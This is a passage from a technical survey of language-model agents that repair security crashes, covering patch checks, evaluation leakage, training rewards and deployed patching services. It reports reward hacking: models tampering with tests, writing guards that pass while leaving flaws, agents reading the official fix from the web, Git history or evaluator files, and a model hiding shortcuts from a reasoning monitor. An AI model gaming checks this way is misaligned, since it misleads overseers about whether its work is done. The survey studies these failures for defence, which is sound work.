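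A special case may also contain no constant for a linter to detect. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) gives an example from a Java charting library. The model added a special case for an empty data series and left in place the call to `createCopy` that it should have replaced. The patch passed all the developers' tests and contained no number or string copied from them.

A patch can also hide a deletion, as GenProg's patches often did. A language model could hide one more neatly, for instance by putting the code behind a condition that is never true. If the loop also sends the linter's warnings back to the model, the model may reword the edit without improving it, which is another case of the oracle-reuse problem.

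On the other hand, linting may catch bad patches that even good tests accept. The rules for assertions and buffers cover the kinds of edit found in PVBench's check-circumventing patches, which passed the maintainers' tests. Yu and colleagues did not test a linter, so their study doesn't show how many good patches these rules would have flagged.

### How well static rules have worked

Crash-repair systems tend to put such rules in the prompt. Kumushi's prompt, for example, forbids enlarging a buffer, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect of that rule separately. During development, Team Atlanta noticed that some agents quickly produced passing patches by removing functions or returning early, especially in projects with few functional tests. The team addressed this with the agent order described earlier. *PatchIsland* does not report any rule that rejected such edits.

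The same paper suggests that a linter might be most useful for bugs that the contest organisers had not planted. After the contest, the team inspected the 42 passing patches that Atlantis had submitted. One of the 28 patches for planted bugs was wrong, compared with ten of the 14 for other bugs. The team attributes these ten errors to a lack of functional tests. One of the ten patches caught an exception from a JSON library and returned nothing, which left the parsing bug in place. An early-return rule would have flagged that patch, but also the correct one for PDFBox.

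The closest measurement of static checking comes from ordinary Java bugs. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six tools that try to identify overfitting patches. Two of the tools judge the code without running it. The study used 819 patches from ten older repair tools and 170 from RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned for repair.

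MIPI, the static tool that looks for anti-patterns, crashed on 425 of the first set and 47 of the second, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison. The other static tool judges how natural the code looks:

| Source of the patches | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Older repair tools | 54% | 51% |
| RepairLLaMA | 79% | 77% |

It accepted wrong patches almost as often as correct ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that it accepted more of RepairLLaMA's patches because language models write natural-looking code even when the code is wrong.

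The study also compared the tools with a developer reviewing patches in random order. Random order did better in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the tool. A filter could do little to help, because in an earlier study each repair tool produced a median of only two distinct patches per bug.

These results are discouraging, but they have little bearing on a rule as specific as a ban on new sanitizer exclusions. They are more relevant to broad rules about deletions and early returns, which also use a patch's form to predict whether it is correct. It makes sense to reject outright any patch that breaks one of the most specific rules, and to use the other rules to decide which patches need more tests or review by a model or a person.

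### When the agent can read the answer

Historical bugs are convenient for testing repair agents because each has a known fix, but that fix is usually public. Le and colleagues describe three ways Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the fix during their tests.

The first was the web, which the agent could reach through search tools that were on by default. In a Go package for the xz compression format, a malformed number could make the program read without limit. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests in a row, and the last fetched the developers' fix. Eleven turns later it submitted a patch that passed both the reproducer and the maintainer test.

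The second was the project's Git history. A bug in bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous HTML, repeated an older issue, and the description gave that issue's number. The agent searched the history for the number, found a commit with the same change as the official fix, and followed it almost line for line. The researchers had left the history in place to see what would happen, and they note that a human developer would have done the same search.

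The third was a configuration file in the container that gave the path to the official patch. An early version of the researchers' own harness ran the agent as root and told it to look for build instructions in a directory that also held the evaluator's files. While working on a null-pointer bug in PHP, the agent listed the directory and read the configuration file. Its edits were textually identical to the official patch. This kind of permission error affected about 5% of the cases in a full run.

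All three agents could have passed every test in the evaluation without understanding the bug. The transcript may also show no intent to cheat, as with the third agent, which was told to use the directory that contained the answer.

Le and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's files and the evaluator's files in separate mounts, so the agent sees only what the harness copies out for it. Their agent now runs without root privileges. They replace the project's history with a single commit and connect the container to an internal network that reaches only the model. An agent with a shell can download a page or fetch new commits even with its search tools turned off.

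None of the 13 surveyed benchmarks and datasets blocks internet access at the network level, and SEC-bench and ARVO both keep the full repository history. PatchAgent's harness removes the history from the copy where it applies patches, but not from the copy that the agent reads.

Isolating the agent can distort the results. Claude Code was sending each shell command to a second, smaller model for a safety check, but the researchers' proxy had no route to that model, so every command waited about two minutes for the request to time out. Large projects need the most commands, so they were delayed most. The delay looked like a weakness of the agent until the researchers checked the proxy's logs.

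Deleting the history also removes evidence that a developer would normally have. AgenticRepair used earlier commits to find the root cause of a PHP bug, and it couldn't have done so in a tree with only one commit. If the commit that the agent copied in the bluemonday case fixed the older issue and not the bug under test, that case is less clearly a leak than the other two, because a developer would normally have had the commit too. A new bug has no official fix to leak, so an operator can safely leave the history in place, but should still keep the held-back inputs and the evaluator's scripts out of the agent's reach.

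## Crash replay as a training reward

Developers can also use passing patches to train the next model. They can fine-tune it on transcripts of successful repairs so that it learns to imitate them, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many repairs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Both methods count a wrong patch that passes as a success. Le and colleagues warn that each such patch teaches the model to write similar surface-level patches, but they did not train a model to test this. Few studies examine crash repair directly, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

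### Fine-tuning on transcripts

*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used agents to turn over 1,000 publicly listed vulnerabilities into repair tasks. Each task has one test that attacks the program and another that checks its ordinary functions. The team recorded Claude Opus 4.5 working on the tasks and fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on about 4,000 of the transcripts. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 5.3% to 35.8% on the team's own benchmark and from 5.7% to 23.6% on PatchEval. The PatchEval result is the better evidence because other researchers assembled its tests. After training, the model ran tests before submitting its fixes, which it had not done before.

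Most of the training tasks were in Python, JavaScript or Go, so it's unclear how much of the gain would carry over to sanitizer crashes in C. Some of the tasks may also have been faulty. The team manually checked 499 other tasks that its pipeline had reported as successes, and 187 failed, most often because the agents had built a mock-up instead of the real software.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, kept only transcripts whose final output passed the task's checks. They trained one model to reproduce crashes, patch vulnerabilities and answer security questions. They evaluated it on reproducing crashes, where its success rate rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, so the result doesn't show whether its patches improved.

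*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines what a test-based filter lets through. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on transcripts that its developers kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result on an input that the bug report described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. A model reviewing them judged 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong, and other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked the verdicts. One of the patches judged wrong skipped the exact path that the test examined, and another removed the HTTPS check from a login service.

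A filter based on crash replay would probably let through many more wrong patches than the tests in Rajan's study, because it doesn't check for particular results as those tests do. In PVBench, 42.3% of the patches that passed both crash replay and regression tests failed the maintainers' tests, though some of those patches may have been valid.

It is also uncertain how much a few wrong examples harm a model. Rajan did not retrain a model without those examples, and cites a preregistered experiment on short Python exercises in which training with leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points.

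### Rewards for repair models

*ATLANTIS* describes a model that Team Atlanta trained with rewards from building and testing patches. The model, based on Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, does not write patches. It reads a summary of the crash and requests definitions of functions and data types over up to four turns. GPT-4.1 then writes the patch from the code it has collected. The reward at each turn is

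*R* = *λ*_fmt *R*_fmt + *λ*_snd *R*_snd,

where *R*_fmt rewards a correctly formatted request and the *λ*s are weights. *R*_snd applies only at the last turn and depends on whether the patch compiles, preserves the program's functions and removes the vulnerability.

In one training case, a web server checked a number from a request against the storage size of a table instead of the number of valid entries. The correct limit was defined in a different file. Without that definition, GPT-4.1's patches consistently failed. The trained model requested the data type that contained the limit, and GPT-4.1 then wrote the correct check.

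The team trained on only seven vulnerabilities. Later versions of the model led to fewer patches that failed to compile, but the report gives no overall figure for the gain. The team also did not grade the patches with an oracle stronger than the reward. The model tended to forget what it had learned from earlier vulnerabilities when training moved to new ones. The experiment shows that build and test results can train a model to find useful code, but it provides little evidence about how such a reward affects the patches.

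Other repair models are trained without running the program. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) explains that test results for vulnerability repair are often unavailable or weak. Among the systems it covers, PairCode and SecRepair reward textual similarity to the reference patch, and Vul-R2 uses a learned verifier. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) also rewards similarity, but tries to give credit to patches that do the same thing with different code. A similarity reward doesn't favour a patch for silencing the reproducer, but it can penalise a valid fix that is designed differently from the reference patch.

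Sanitizer reports make a better reward for producing crashes than for repairing them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a model to write inputs that trigger a given vulnerability. An input is rewarded only if the sanitizer reports the expected type of error and the crash stack has the expected innermost project function. Two different flaws can match on both, but the model has at least caused a real memory error in the right place. A repair model would be rewarded when the sanitizer reports nothing, which is much weaker evidence of success.

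### A group of eight patches

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used in *ATLANTIS*, has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. The advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r*_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

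Suppose a model writes eight patches for one crash. Three are correct, two are guards that stop the reproducer from crashing the program but leave the flaw, and three still crash. If a patch gets a reward of 1 for passing the replay and 0 for failing, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each passing patch has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.48 = +0.77, whether or not it is correct. The table shows how two other rewards would change these advantages.

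| Reward | Three correct patches | Two wrong guards | Three patches that still crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing the replay | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 1 for also passing a stricter check that rejects the guards | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 1 for passing both, ½ for the replay alone | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |

When the replay is the only check, the wrong guards receive two-fifths of the positive weight, which is also the group's false discovery rate. With the stricter check, training penalizes the wrong guards instead of rewarding them, and it reinforces the correct patches more strongly.

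Hard bugs are a particular problem because rarer passes receive more weight. If a share *p* of the group passes, each passing patch has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). If only one patch in eight passes and it is a wrong guard, its advantage is +2.65, more than three times as large as before. For 59 bugs in PVBench, every passing patch failed the maintainer test. On bugs like these, the reward could reinforce only wrong patches.

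### Reward hacking on code tests

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured it while training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 256 programming tasks whose test setups had deliberate loopholes, such as editable tests and exposed answers. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on 8,000 honest transcripts and 3,000 that exploited loopholes. They counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden correctness check.

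Hacks were rare in the first 50 training steps, then increased quickly. They made up 36.9% of attempts over all 160 steps and 66% in the last ten. On 120 new tasks with the same kinds of weakness, the share of hacks rose from zero before training to 83% afterwards. The reward kept rising while the model's real ability stayed about the same.

The team then repeated the training with different responses to suspected hacks. The last column gives the share of the 120 new tasks that the model truly solved at least once in eight attempts.

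| Response to a suspected hack | Hacks during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| No reward if a model sees a hack in the reasoning or code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| No reward if a model sees a hack in the code alone | 0.25% | 39.2% |
| No reward if execution checks detect a hack | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Remove the whole task from training | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Leave the attempt out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
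| Let the attempt keep its reward, but repair the tests | 0.06% | 46.7% |

(Before training, the model solved 24.2%.)

After about 67 steps, the monitor that read the model's reasoning was catching under 1% of hacks. Lu and colleagues say this happened because the model learned to present its shortcuts as routine engineering, and they cite a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues for the same effect. Removing whole tasks failed because it had eliminated 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55.

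Repairing the tests gave the best result, though its lead over excluding the suspicious attempts was only just significant (*p* = 0.043). The statistics account for variation between tasks but not between training runs.

Most of this hacking involved tampering with the tests or reading their data. In crash repair, an operator can prevent much of that by grading on a clean copy, but this doesn't stop a model from adding a guard near the crash, which is an ordinary edit to the program's code and needs no loophole in the harness. The closest case in Lu and colleagues' study is a separate set of 32 tasks with locked-down test setups but only two or three tests each, where a solution can pass by handling only the tested cases.

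The rates themselves shouldn't carry over to program repair. Lu and colleagues built their tasks to be exploitable and showed the model how to exploit them, but even without such preparation, existing repair agents write wrong patches that pass. Training could therefore reward a repair model's wrong patches from the first step. Whether it would then make them more common depends on how easily the model can write correct ones.

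*Countdown-Code* (2026) defines reward hacking more narrowly, counting only confirmed cheating among solutions that pass the visible tests, and notes that failing the hidden tests doesn't prove cheating. The distinction between cheating and honest mistakes matters for judging a model's behaviour, and Rajan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that hacking learned in coding environments can spread to broader misbehaviour. However, GRPO computes the same advantage in both cases.

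### Stricter rewards and cleaner transcripts

The most direct remedy is to run more inputs before granting the reward. For their 32 locked-down tasks, Lu and colleagues generated five new inputs per task and compared the passing solutions' outputs. If the outputs differed, a repair agent wrote a new test, using the reference solution to supply the expected answer. They report that this cut hacking on these tasks tenfold. Fix2Fit similarly grouped candidate patches by their behaviour, so the method could suit crash repair. However, comparing outputs won't reveal a mistake that all the patches share, and determining which patch is right requires a reference.

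Injected flaws could supply that reference. *CyberForge* (2026) builds training tasks by weakening an existing security check in a program, confirming that the unit tests still pass, and finding an input that crashes only the weakened version. The original code is a known fix, which would allow an output comparison for every task. But the correct repair always restores a check, so a model trained only on such tasks might become even more inclined to add checks.

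Evaluating the trained model also requires tests that the reward never uses. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) holds out such tests when training a model to write secure code. The security part of the reward is 0 if any attack in a fixed set succeeds and 1 otherwise, and a separate part is the share of unit tests passed. The final score comes from 164 other tasks, whose tests never contributed to the reward.

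Graded rewards address a different problem. When every attempt fails, pass-or-fail results give a model nothing to learn from. *Mastermind* (2026), which trains a model to plan how to reproduce crashes, gives credit for eight levels of progress and makes the last step worth the most. In repair, partial credit could still reinforce wrong patches. In the group of eight above, half credit for stopping the reproducer left the wrong guards with an advantage of zero. But if the group had two wrong guards, six patches that still crashed and no correct patch, half credit would give each guard an advantage of +1.73. Full credit would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount.

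A penalty for deleting code would discourage some bad patches, but also correct ones that remove a second `free` or a backdoor. No one seems to have tested such a penalty directly in crash repair. According to *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair*, the general repair system AdaPatcher combines test results with a reward for making fewer changes. This reward would also discourage large deletions, but it might make guards at the crash site more common, because such a guard is often the smallest patch that passes.

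For fine-tuning, developers can clean the transcripts after collecting them. In a larger pass over the SWE-agent-LM-32B data, Rajan identified 324 wrong fixes and, for 290 of them, produced tests that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails. Developers have to run each new test on the reference fix first, because in an earlier trial, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote for this purpose rejected it.

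Wrong patches can also serve as examples of what to avoid. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) pairs correct and incorrect edits at the same place in the code and gives a pair more weight in training if the incorrect edit passed the verifier.

Another approach is to filter individual steps. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) found in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that training only on passing transcripts improved a model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4%. When they also kept the failed transcripts but did not train on the steps a critic model judged wrong, the improvement was 3.7%. The same method might help with passing crash repairs such as Codex's libsndfile patch, where the agent worked out the right check and then replaced most of it with guards in the loop. The model could be trained on the diagnosis but not on the final edit, if the critic recognised the edit as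 wrong.

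## Patching agents in use, 2025–2026

Google and OpenAI send model-written security patches to open-source maintainers. People at the two companies review the patches first, so the ones maintainers receive have usually passed more checks than a crash replay.

### CodeMender

Google DeepMind announced its patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025. DeepMind researchers Raluca Ada Popa and Four Flynn, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said they had "upstreamed" 72 security fixes in six months, to projects of up to 4.5 million lines. Upstreaming normally means a project has accepted the change. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many bugs the agent attempted and how many patches the projects declined. According to SecurityBrief, a person saw a patch only after automatic checks indicated that it fixed the underlying problem, worked as intended and followed the project's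 style.

*Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) announced in July 2026 that CodeMender was open to Google Cloud customers. According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026), CodeMender scans the code for flaws, writes an exploit for each suspected flaw, and runs it in a sandbox that the customer controls. If the exploit works, CodeMender writes a patch, and a model acting as judge examines it. A developer then receives the diff and must approve it before the repository changes.

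The customer also configures the sandbox, including its access to directories and the network, according to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*. Some of the isolation problems described earlier therefore depend on how carefully each customer sets up the sandbox.

CodeMender's judge is meant to catch fixes that break something else in the application. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* adds that it checks patches against the organisation's own rules. Replaying the crash can't do either. In principle, a judge given PHP's manual could flag the guard that made `range(9.9, '0')` fail, even if no test covered that call. But a judge can be wrong, as the models that filtered CodeRover-S's patches sometimes were. Help Net Security gives no error rate for CodeMender's judge, which may well be more accurate than those 2025 models.

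In the preview, the same agent writes the exploit and the patch. If the agent finds only one of two routes to a flaw, its exploit will test only that route, and its patch may leave the other open. A fuzzer's reproducer at least comes from outside the agent.

In late July, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, which now supplies it with crash reproducers. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), OSS-Fuzz passes the crash details and source code to CodeMender, which explores several hypotheses about the root cause in parallel. The service covers memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects. A patch must compile, stop the crash and cause no failures in the functionality tests. During the beta, Google engineers also review each proposed patch by hand.

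That is essentially the standard repair loop with a human reviewer at the end. Kilian and Ingram don't mention fuzzing the patched program or replaying variant inputs, although OSS-Fuzz already has a fuzzer for every project it covers. They also don't report how many patches the engineers reject or the maintainers accept.

### OpenAI's kernel patches

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *A thousand fewer paths to root* that one run of an automated pipeline had validated and written patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, at an API cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw let an ordinary user of a machine gain full control of it (local privilege escalation).

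Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports the results of each stage. Agents reading the code found 2,308 possible bugs, and a second group of agents reproduced 1,724 of them in virtual machines. A third group built 1,169 working exploits on a standard Linux distribution. OpenAI then grouped the exploits that used the same flaw, which left 948 distinct flaws.

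The evidence that the flaws are real is therefore strong, but less is public about how OpenAI validated the patches. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* quotes OpenAI as saying that it gives the model the relevant source code and tells it to run static checks, follow the practices of nearby code and look for variants of the bug. Security researchers then review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. OpenAI is cautious about the patches, writing in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) that it believes they can be correct and robust to attack variants "with human expert-guided iteration".

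Help Net Security doesn't report whether OpenAI reran each exploit on the patched kernel. That test would be easy to add, but passing it would be weak evidence of a fix, because kernel exploits often depend on exactly how objects are laid out in memory. A patch that only changes the size of a structure can break the exploit without removing the flaw.

An exploit may also use the wrong flaw. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these exploits had gained control through an unknown bug instead of the assigned one. A repair loop that replayed one of those 20 would have rejected a correct patch for the assigned bug, because the exploit would still have worked. OpenAI has since added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

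| System | Evidence of the flaw | Reported checks on the patch | Who reviews it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender preview | Exploit written by the agent | Model judge | The customer's developer |
| CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz | Fuzzer's reproducer | Build, crash replay, functionality tests | Google engineers, during the beta |
| OpenAI's kernel pipeline | Exploit written by agents | Static checks and variant analysis, which the prompt asks for | OpenAI's security researchers |

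The number of OpenAI's patches that maintainers have accepted is unknown. By the end of the ten-day scan and analysis, 61 of the 948 flaws had a fix in the main kernel, 43 had staging patches, and 299 were being publicly reported or discussed. Other people probably wrote most of the 61 fixes. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, so the other 360 were already known, which equals the sum of the 61 and the 299. The match could be a coincidence, but TechRadar also describes the 61 as flaws that maintainers had already patched when OpenAI finished.

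By 5 November, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. It was too early to measure the outcomes, which would be more useful than the number sent.

### What a merge shows

A merge is better evidence about a single patch than rerunning the crash reproducer without getting a sanitizer report, partly because a maintainer can judge things sanitizers don't check, such as whether the change fits the design and whether the next developer will understand it.

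A merge rate is harder to interpret because maintainers see only the patches that somebody chose to send, so the rate depends on both the agent and the people who review its patches before submission. Suppose a repair loop produces 100 passing patches, 40 of them wrong. Reviewers discard 36 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5 correct ones, then submit the other 59. Even if maintainers merge all 59, only 4 of those (7%) are wrong, compared with 40% of the loop's passing patches. Of the 33 CodeRover-S patches that stopped the crash, for example, nine were submitted and five were merged.

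Operators also choose where to send patches. Google does not send CodeMender's patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, so those projects' objections to such code never appear as rejected patches.

A low fix rate can also be misleading. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) covers a study by the security company Tuskira of 1,596 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found and Anthropic reported to open-source projects. About 6% had a fix in the project's own code at the time of the count. Outside firms had confirmed about 91% of the findings they checked, and maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so bad reports don't explain the low rate. Maintainers need time to write, review and release a fix. Some also release fixes without crediting the report, so the 6% is a lower bound.

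Linux maintainers have the same problem. New kernel features and fixes go in during a merge window at the start of each release cycle. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counts 19,671 commits in the latest window, up from a typical 13,000 to 14,000, and attributes much of the growth to AI. With so many commits, maintainers may take a long time to reach a good patch and may review a poor one too quickly.

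Even a carefully reviewed patch can leave a flaw partly open after it is merged. Help Net Security's *Multi-patch vulnerability fixes can leave open source exposed* (2026) reports on a University of Texas at Dallas study of 1,646 publicly catalogued open-source vulnerabilities with more than one patch. In 641 of them, an earlier patch had been incomplete. About one in fifteen vulnerabilities with any linked patch has several, so roughly 2.6% of vulnerabilities with a linked patch had a fix later recorded as incomplete. The true share must be higher, because some incomplete fixes go unnoticed.

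One of their examples is an integer overflow in Linux's XFS file system from 2012. In simplified form, the first fix was this check:

```c
int count = read_u32(disk);     // unsigned on disk, signed here
if (count > MAX_ENTRIES)
    return ERROR;
```

With the first patch, the program returns an error for a file with a large positive count. If the count is 4,294,967,295, however, converting it to a signed integer normally gives −1, which is below the limit, so the program continues. The developers fixed this 18 days later by making `count` unsigned. Both versions would have passed a replay with a large positive count, and the people who merged the first version also missed the flaw.

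Oren Yomtov of Terra Security, whose analysis appears in Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026), searched published advisories for fixes that a later advisory called incomplete or bypassable. The share of such fixes among open-source fixes on GitHub rose about eightfold in 2026. The count as reported doesn't separate model-written patches from human ones, so it can't show whether model-written patches caused the rise. More people may be looking for broken fixes. Yomtov suggests the same explanation for his finding that fixes for vulnerabilities already under attack are reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors.

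A project's own developers can also release a fix that is too narrow, and correcting it can take months. In March 2026 the developers of Roundcube, a webmail program, blocked it from following links to private network addresses, but their check missed other ways of writing the same address. Closing the remaining gaps took three more advisories, the last in August.

### 1Password's test of two agents

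Merged patches give little information about the ones reviewers rejected. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, an August 2026 study from 1Password by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, graded every patch that two agents wrote, except those where the agent had looked up the answer. The agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with ChatGPT 5.5, worked on six serious vulnerabilities in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

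The researchers allowed the agent a single attempt in some runs, let it revise its patch using a validator in others, and let it explore freely in the rest. They also varied the prompt, including how complete and accurate its information was. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known exploit path without wrongly changing the application's behaviour.

1Password reported that 26% of the 6,080 patches fully resolved the flaw and 49.3% left an exploit path open. Much of the remaining quarter may be patches that wrongly changed the program's behaviour. Mierczuk and colleagues describe familiar faults, such as patches that covered only some of the vulnerable code and fragile guards that passed the tests but missed the root cause.

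The 26% is an average over all the conditions, including those in which the researchers deliberately gave the agent bad information. A different mix of prompts would have produced a different number, so the 26% is not an estimate of how often a deployed agent succeeds. The other 74% is not a false discovery rate like the 42% from PVBench, because many of the patches never had to pass a test before grading.

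The study also covers only six vulnerabilities, with about a thousand patches each, so it provides little evidence about others, and the researchers chose ones whose official fixes were complicated. Language models graded the patches instead of a sanitizer. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, and the other model graded it too. The researchers averaged the scores and had people review disagreements. The models had the official fix as a baseline, which should make judging easier than it was for the models that filtered CodeRover-S's patches, but they could still have marked down a valid fix of a different design. 1Password is a security vendor, and the paper also introduces its own tool for testing patches.

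The data are therefore not enough to conclude that highly automated pipelines are more likely to do harm than to fix a known flaw. The earlier comparison of correct and wrong guidance (65% success against 15.2%) is more useful because it used the same bugs for both. In a deployed pipeline, that guidance usually comes from another agent's diagnosis of the bug. OpenAI's reviewers found that one in ten of the early exploits used a different bug from the one the agent had named. A patching agent that relied on such a report would have started from the wrong flaw.
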